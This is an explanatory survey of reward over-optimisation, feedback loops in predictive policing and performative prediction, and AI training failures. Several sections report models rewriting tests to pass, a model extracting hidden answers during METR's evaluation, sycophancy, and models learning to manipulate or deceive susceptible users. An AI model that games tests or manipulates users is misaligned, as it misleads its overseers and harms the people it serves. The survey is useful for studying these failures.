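Larger proxies and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion; both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the view that capability alone makes a proxy fail sooner, though neither model was large by current standards.

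*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a limit set by the data. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. All three studies used a model as the judge of true quality, so they show how one model's preferences diverge from another's, and human preferences could behave differently.

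### Reward hacking in coding tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. To count cases of it, a researcher has to check answers against both the measure and the purpose, and checking the purpose usually takes a lot of work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing a test of the answer, and its reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and never used that result in training, so any answer that passed the test but failed the arithmetic check was a hack.

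Only two of eight openly available models learned to cheat when trained on this reward with reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning as before, several models now cheated heavily. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 96% of problems in the final evaluation, by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. In another experiment, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, models began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were.

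This is probably the clearest experimental contrast with the health-care program. The flawed filter passed on a small fault, as the cost label had, but reinforcement learning then turned that fault into the model's usual behaviour.

The set-up is artificial. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which also lets a model rewrite its own tests, cautions that companies do not normally give coding systems such access. Removing permission to edit the file would be simpler. Khalifa and colleagues reply that work published in 2025 had documented the same kind of tampering in the environments where companies train their models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a different design, in which a lenient evaluator supplies the reward and a strict one is used only for auditing. Both designs depend on a measure that the model never trains on.

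### Three time horizons for one model

Reward hacking can also spoil the tests that outsiders run on finished models. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

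| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

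The COMPAS dispute was also about which rate to calculate, but COMPAS could not influence the records ProPublica used to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct made its score ambiguous, and a better statistic would not have recovered the missing data.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, as they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this requirement, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

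### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

The theorems assume a robot that maximises its reward, and a trained model may be nothing like that. Training changes a network so that its behaviour earns more reward, but the network need not represent the reward or try to maximise it. Neth notes that it is controversial to model AI systems as maximisers of any utility function, and sets the debate aside. *Countdown-Code* found that six of eight models trained on an exploitable reward did not exploit it, which is good evidence for doubting that trained models maximise reward. If "proxy" means the goal a system pursues, the reward is often a poor guess at that goal.

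Over-optimisation does not depend on the system's goals, though. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model's parameters never change. The optimisation comes from using the proxy to select among the model's answers, and the gold score still falls once *n* is large enough. The objection therefore weakens predictions about how a particular model will behave, especially the prediction that it will sacrifice everything for its reward, but it does not make a flawed reward safe to select on.

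### When training on human priorities backfires

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that putting what people care about directly into training can make a system worse, even by those same priorities, although the health-care study seems to suggest that developers should do this.

Their main example is a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is far more serious than raising a false alarm, so a developer might weight pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other classes during training. Autor and colleagues compared this with training on unweighted errors and applying the 99-to-1 weighting to the finished predictions. Over five runs, weighting afterwards gave an average weighted loss of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 from weighting during training. It also did better on average in the other tests, although for two of the lung and heart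 conditions the final classifications were no more useful.

The proposed explanation is that training shapes both what the network learns to tell apart and which answer it gives. The weights are right for choosing the answer but can weaken the learning. With only two classes, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a weighted prediction of about 92%, and one with a 50% chance should get 99%. Those outputs are so close that the network gains little by learning to distinguish the two patients.

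This doesn't justify using cost as the label, because both versions of the X-ray network learned from the same diagnoses and differed only in the weights used in training. Unweighted predictions with no later adjustment did significantly worse than weighted training, so the human priorities still had to be applied, either in training or afterwards. Autor and colleagues see a similarity to fairness research that found it better to train an unconstrained predictor first and balance outcomes between groups afterwards. Their results cover only classifiers, and they leave sequential settings to future work. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no table of probabilities that a developer can reweight at the end.

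### A bad objective or a failure to learn a good one

A system can also go wrong when its objective is sound. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the objective they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). With the cost label, the gap was between the ideal and design specifications. Rudner and Toner put Amazon's experimental résumé-screening tool in the same category. It learned to favour résumés like those of people the company had already hired, so it gave lower ratings to résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

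Goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and the revealed behaviour. A system learns to pursue something that earned full reward in training but differs from the intended goal in new conditions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a paper on it by Rohin Shah and colleagues, subtitled *Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals*. Suppose a hospital trains an agent to enrol the sickest patients and rewards it using a flawless measure of illness. In the training hospital, all of the sickest patients happen to be on one ward. An agent that learns to enrol the people on that ward earns the same reward as one that learns the intended goal. At a second hospital, it may efficiently enrol the people on the equivalent ward even if they are not the sickest.

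The bias cases are evidence that systems can be given bad objectives, but they provide almost no evidence about goal misgeneralisation. The health-care program predicted cost well for both Black and White patients, so it had learned its assigned task. The gender classifiers failed at theirs, much more often for darker-skinned women, but mislabelling a photograph is an error of recognition, not the skilled pursuit of a different goal.

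The remedy that worked for the health-care program would not help the hypothetical agent, because the agent's reward already measures illness correctly. Checking the agent against a second measure of illness would not expose the problem either if the patients came from the training hospital. To expose it, someone would have to move the sick patients to another ward and see whom the agent enrolled.

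## Predictive policing loops in a model, a simulation and a field trial

The cost label was a poor measure of illness before the health-care program made any predictions, but a crime forecast can make its own data worse. Police patrol the places on the forecast, record the crimes they find there, and add those records to the data for the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it is later trained on. Researchers have looked for it in a simulation of Oakland, a mathematical model and a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and the trial seems at first to contradict the other two.

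### Oakland's drug records

To measure bias in police records, a researcher needs a count of crimes from another source. For most crimes, no such count exists at the city level. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime for *To predict and serve?* because health surveys ask people about drug use. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, an artificial list of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a city grid.

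By these estimates, drug use was spread fairly evenly, with more users where more people lived. But in the police records, drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, as in the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. For any one square, the forecast crime rate at time *t* is

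λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum covers its past crimes, recorded at times *tᵢ*. Each new record raises the forecast by θω at once, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Because the formula treats recorded crime as if it were all crime, it flagged the squares that police records already over-represented. That is how Black residents came to face twice the white rate of targeted policing. For people of other races, the rate was 1.5 times the white one.

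In the first run, the forecasts had no effect on the records, so there was no loop. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted square and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere. The gap grew almost automatically, because extra records raise the forecast under the formula, and how fast it grew depended on the assumed 20%. The run shows that nothing in the algorithm prevents a loop, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how strong one was in any real police department.

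Lum answered several critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, which she wrote after the article appeared. Some objected that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live might misplace the crimes. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not dealing. She added that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

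Others pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum answered that she and Isaac had picked drugs because of the survey data, and that their argument applied to any police records not corrected for bias. She also argued that some communities are more likely than others to report crime. This is fair, but it goes further than the Oakland evidence, because a burglary victim has a reason to call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, while few drug users report themselves.

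### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one police officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols A if the ball was red and B if it was black.
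3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of all crime and the chance that the officer patrols A the next day. Ideally, the estimate would settle at A's true share. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer is unprejudiced and finds crime in each neighbourhood at the true rate.

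When the two crime rates are equal and the urn starts with *n_r* red balls and *n_b* black ones, the long-run share of red is a random draw from the distribution Beta(*n_r*, *n_b*), although it should be one half. The probability density of a share *x* is proportional to *x*^(*n_r* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*n_b* − 1), which does not depend on the crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

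A longer history makes the result less random but no more accurate, because the urn then settles close to its starting share. Oakland's two neighbourhoods with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 on record. If those were the starting balls and the true rates were equal, the urn would almost always settle between 58% and 65% red, so years of patrols would leave the old imbalance roughly unchanged. An officer who chose between the neighbourhoods by tossing a fair coin would soon have records showing that their rates were similar.

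If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. If the urn is half red, 47.6% of the new balls will be red, which is correct. But once the urn is 47.6% red, the officer visits A less often, and only 45.2% of the new balls are red. Whatever the mix, the new balls are less red than the urn, so the share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B, with probability 1.

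This shift can take a very long time if old balls are never removed from the urn, because the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. Starting from 100 of each, A's share would drop to a quarter only after more than 20 million recorded crimes. A bigger gap in crime rates speeds this up, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol does. The researchers also simulated Oakland's two busiest neighbourhoods, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. In proportion to those rates, the first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share went to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

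### What residents' reports change

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, and those arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let reports have weight *w_r* and crimes discovered by officers have weight *w_d*, with the two weights adding up to 1. Reports now add balls of both colours every day, while discovered crimes still add balls only for the neighbourhood on patrol. Under these rules the urn settles at a single share of red balls:

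*x** = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

Here λ* is A's true share of crime, and κ measures how heavily reports count in comparison with the difference in discovered crime:

κ = *w_r*(*r_A* + *r_B*) / [*w_d*(*d_B* − *d_A*)]

The *r* terms are the rates at which residents report crime in each neighbourhood, and the *d* terms are the rates at which a visiting officer discovers it. The model assumes that both equal the true crime rate.

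With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 21, and *x** is 11 − √(121 − 10), or about 0.464. Other weights give the following results.

| Weight of residents' reports | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 1 (reports only) | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.01 | 9.0% |
| 0 (discovered crimes only) | 0% |

The loop's effect therefore depends heavily on the kind of crime. It lowers A's share of patrols by about one percentage point when half the weight is on calls from the public, but leaves A with almost no patrols when nearly all the weight is on what officers find themselves.

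The assumption that residents report crime at the true rate is doubtful, and reporting may depend on how the police behave. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) cites research from Milwaukee that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

### Correcting the inputs

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how often the officer visited each neighbourhood. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the records. When the officer discovers a crime, they draw a second ball from the urn and record the crime by adding a ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

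Suppose the urn is 90% red and both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10%. In 100 days, the officer visits A about 90 times and finds nine crimes, and visits B ten times and finds one. Each crime in A has a 10% chance of staying in the data, and the one in B has a 90% chance, so on average each neighbourhood adds 0.9 of a ball. In general, if *x* is the red share, the probability of adding a red ball is *x* × λ_A × (1 − *x*) and the probability of adding a black one is (1 − *x*) × λ_B × *x*. The ratio of these probabilities is λ_A to λ_B, the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever the urn contains. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

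Reports from residents do not need this thinning, because they do not depend on where the officer went. The method changes only the records that go into the forecasting software, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

The researchers tested the correction on Lum and Isaac's version of PredPol, running each simulation 300 times over a year. Without the correction, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not converge on the right split between neighbourhoods. These uncorrected forecasts seemed to remain vulnerable to the loop even when the data included many residents' reports. With the correction, the forecasts fluctuated around the right split, but they were still noisy.

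The method requires knowing which crimes officers discovered and how likely the officers were to be in the area. This information is fairly easy to get from a police database, but the equivalent is hard to get for developers who train language models on web text that other models may have written. The method also depends on officers finding crime at the true rate once they arrive. If they stop Black residents more readily than white residents for the same behaviour, adjusting for the number of visits leaves that bias in the data. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail in such conditions.

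### The trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial of the algorithm on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had time to spare. Either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random each day, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. Both kinds of map targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

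Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the outcome because they were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as Brantingham and colleagues disclosed on the first page of the published article.

Across the three divisions, the racial make-up of the people arrested was almost the same whichever map officers used. The p-value was 0.70, which means that if the choice of map made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 70% of the time. Total arrests were not significantly higher on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled.

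| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per recorded crime, analysts | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

(The researchers scaled North Hollywood's algorithm figures to match its larger number of analyst days.)

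Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's boxes having two to three times as much recorded crime. Arrests per crime were significantly lower in Foothill and did not differ significantly in the other two divisions. Adjusting for recorded crime this way assumes that it is a fair measure of crime. Lum and Isaac dispute that assumption, although their objection is weaker for burglary than for drug offenses.

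The p-value of 0.70 is less informative than it looks, because the test mostly compared arrests that had little to do with either map. Only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes. A separate test of arrests inside the boxes also found no significant difference by race (p = 0.40), but it covered few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76% in the algorithm's (158 of 208). That difference could easily be chance, but the test could also have missed a real increase of the same size.

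Isaac similarly argued in his dissertation that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. He also objected that the trial had counted arrests of every kind, most of them unrelated to the three property crimes on the maps. When he converted arrests in the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents of each group, he found a statistically significant rise for Black residents but none for Latino or white residents.

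His re-analysis is weaker than his criticism. He appears to have run the tests on arrest rates as if they were numbers of arrests. Foothill had two arrests of Black people in the analysts' boxes and nine in the algorithm's. Because few Black people live there, the rates per 100,000 are far larger than those counts, and testing them as counts makes the result look much more certain than 11 arrests can support. Isaac co-wrote the Oakland simulation, so he was no more neutral in this dispute than PredPol's founders.

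### Why the trial and the simulation can both be right

The first reason is that the Los Angeles algorithm used crimes that victims mostly report themselves. Such data corresponds to the upper rows of the urn table, where the loop does little damage, while Oakland's drug records belong near the bottom. Brantingham and colleagues are hopeful about using the same method and types of data in other cities, but write that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs become arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

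The comparison was also narrow, since it tested only whether the algorithm led to more bias than the department's analysts did. On control days, officers still received a map of 20 hot spots, which an analyst had drawn up using the department's own information. If both maps sent patrols to the same over-policed neighbourhoods, the trial would find no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues say their study offers no guidance on whether the arrests themselves were biased.

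Finally, the trial could not track a feedback loop, which builds up over time. Each division alternated at random between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day, so crimes recorded on an algorithm day could influence an analyst's map the next morning, and vice versa. Any gradual distortion would have affected both. To detect it, researchers would need to assign some areas to each system for months and keep separate records for the two groups.

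### Real predictions from 38 places

The Markup and the news site Gizmodo later obtained the predictions that PredPol had delivered, which earlier researchers had lacked. The company had left them on an unprotected cloud server. After removing places with too little data or uncertain dates of use, the reporters had more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. They compared these with census figures for block groups, which usually have between 600 and 3,000 residents.

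In 32 of the 38 places, the most targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the least targeted block groups had a higher proportion of white residents. The software directed patrols in Haverhill, Massachusetts, to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

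The pattern was widespread but weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between a block group's number of predictions and its share of Black residents was 0.16, and for white residents it was −0.26. Ten places did not follow the pattern, and in some of them the predictions fell on car parks and shopping centres in wealthier areas.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that areas with more patrol boxes were those where residents reported more crime. The Markup's data showed who lived in the areas where PredPol predicted crime, but The Markup could not rule out MacDonald's explanation because it could not check whether the predicted crimes had occurred.

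PredPol had said that its software should not be used for drug crime, but the data show that some departments used it for that anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software produced nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences, and police there arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white people. MacDonald responded that police agencies make their own decisions. The urn model predicts the worst distortion for crimes like drug offences, so a finding about burglary and car theft in Los Angeles offers little reassurance about drug predictions in Piscataway.

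PredPol also knew of a possible remedy. A 2018 study led by one of its founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

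A feedback loop requires officers to follow the forecasts, and evidence on whether they do is thin. The Markup sent more than 100 records requests to police agencies, and most refused to release any data. In the 11 departments that provided arrest records, it found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, although the department may not have logged every response. In Los Angeles, an inspector general's review of patrol logs found that officers spent less than a minute in most predicted locations and more than an hour in a few.

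## Performative prediction and feedback loops in language models

Police in Plainfield seem to have ignored most of their crime forecasts, but banks, hospitals and social media companies act on predictions all the time. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

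### The definitions and a worked example

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once people use a model with parameters θ. Three definitions follow:

- Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces. In symbols, PR(θ) is the expected value of the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) when the cases *z* come from D(θ).
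- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the available models.

Suppose a model predicts a single number, θ, and the outcome then averages 10 + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If the model is trained to minimise squared error, it predicts the average of its data, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ.

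| ε | Predictions, starting from 0 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Swings more and more widely |

In the first row, 20 is stable because predicting 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20, which is 20. When ε is 1.2, the stable point is −50, but retraining moves predictions away from it. The negative values of ε describe predictions that undermine themselves, such as a forecast of an empty road that sends drivers onto it.

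Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ and so has a single minimum. It must also be smooth, so that a change in the data or the parameters changes its slope by at most β times as much. Changing the parameters by one unit must shift the data by at most ε, and ε must be less than γ/β. They measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is 1, and with ε at 0.5 the distance to the stable point, 20, halves each round.

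If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The researchers also used credit records for 18,357 people to simulate a lender whose applicants could change three of their ten recorded features to look like safer borrowers. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only slightly, but not when they changed them a lot.

### Stable and optimal models can both mislead

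In the example above, the stable prediction is also the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast to show how the two can differ. There are two kinds of coin, marked *X* = 1 and *X* = −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), but the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

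With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model gives the first kind of coin a 76.7% chance of heads, which is its true chance. The optimal model forecasts 90%, but the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, 0.170 compared with 0.179, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal coin model has an error of 0.197 and looks worse than the stable model. It is better only after deployment, when its own forecasts have changed the coins. A test on existing data would therefore miss both the advantage of steering and any harm it did.

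A model can have low performative risk and still be wrong about the world. In the urn model of policing that Ensign and colleagues studied, all patrols can end up in one neighbourhood. Every new record then comes from that neighbourhood, so a forecast that all crime happens there always matches the new records. That forecast is both stable and optimal by the definitions above, even if nearly half the crime happens elsewhere.

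Retraining can also settle on a model that works badly for a minority. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generated artificial data with 80% of cases from one group and 20% from another, which no simple linear model could fit for both groups. After 30 rounds of ordinary retraining with a moderate feedback effect, accuracy was 90% for the larger group and 54% for the smaller. With a method that gives more weight to cases with large errors, accuracy was 74% and 66%. Overall accuracy fell from 84% to 73%, so a developer who tracked only the average would have preferred the first model.

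### Changed records and changed worlds

Predictive policing was a secondary motivation for this theory. Perdomo and colleagues mention it in their introduction alongside traffic, recommendations and share prices, and cite the Oakland simulation and the urn model only in an appendix. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy it described. Policing is more prominent in work on fairness. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) opens with it, and Peet-Pare and colleagues use it as their "simple example" of performativity.

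These papers describe different loops. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, patrols deter crime, so less of it happens. In Peet-Pare and colleagues' example, patrols detect more crime, as in the urn, where the amount of crime never changes. D(θ) covers both because it describes only the data, but the two cases call for different checks. If only the records have changed, a survey of victims would not show the same change, and police could correct for the number of patrols. If patrols have prevented burglaries, the survey would also show a fall, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the area no longer needs patrols.

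*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. If staff give the high-risk patients extra care and it works, a model retrained on the results will underestimate the risk for similar patients who don't get that care. A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if doctors withdraw treatment because of it. The patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction, and even corrected records can't show what would have happened with treatment.

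### Training on users' approval

A language model's answers can influence later training if users rate them. Such ratings were part of the reason OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Soon after the update's release on 25 April 2025, users complained that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

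In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

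Because users' ratings had helped train the model, testing it with users had the same weakness as checking the health-care program against cost. But the case is weak evidence of a runaway feedback loop, because it covers only one round of training and a few days of use, and OpenAI's account does not show that the model changed what users wanted. Reward hacking, in which the model earned approval without giving better answers, is enough to explain what happened.

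Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the incentive more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Such a failure would barely change an average over all users. The bias auditors' practice of testing groups separately would help here, provided that someone thought to test the susceptible users as a group. Additional safety training sometimes reduced the manipulation and sometimes made it subtler.

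A feedback loop can also occur without retraining. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a model revise social media posts after showing it its earlier attempts and their results. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. The model's weights didn't change, so an auditor who compared them before and after would have found no difference.

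### Training on models' own text

Model-written text can also enter later training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round.

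Most of this damage comes from throwing old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old data each round with keeping it and adding new text. In their linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while accumulating it keeps the error below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models. This fits a theorem by Bertrand and colleagues, cited by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, that retraining a generative model converges if model-made data are a small enough share of the total. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call model collapse a hypothetical scenario, which seems fair as long as developers keep their human-written text.

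One result is less reassuring about small amounts of synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified regression problem that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop larger datasets from improving a model. This outcome is milder than gibberish, though the paper also calls it collapse.

Training text can also pass on a trait that readers cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The trait generally did not pass between different base models. Checking the arithmetic was enough to find the cheats in the Countdown-Code training data, but reading these numbers would not have revealed the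 preference for owls.

All of these feedback loops affect the training data, which can become less like what people write even if people go on writing as before. The developer's best protection is therefore to keep data from before the loop began, but this helps little if the model changes how people write or what they believe.

### When a system gains by shifting its own data

Each round of ordinary retraining fits a model to the latest data without accounting for how that model may change the data. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover a system that learns to shift its data because doing so improves its score.

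*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is present if doing so would improve performance, revealed if the training method could learn to exploit it, and pursued if the system does exploit it.

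They built two small tests in which the incentive is always present. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its past self. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses one point in the next round. A learner trained to maximize only the present reward should defect.

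Learners with ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, learners often gave up present performance to improve their future data, although their stated objective had not changed. Selection favoured those that happened to have made their own future easier. Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma even without such selection, and kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

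The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited the next. This worked well in the small tests, though some settings still produced up to 20% cooperation. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests and drove users away faster. The additional shift appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

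Companies that keep whichever version of a product retains the most users may be running a similar selection process, even if each version learns only to predict the next click. This is an inference from the experiments, not an observed result. Krueger and colleagues stress that their recommender shifts its users "by construction", because they wrote the rule that showing an article increases interest in its topic. Williams and colleagues also simulated the users who were manipulated in their experiments. The GPT-4o update reached real people, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model gained by making them easier to please.

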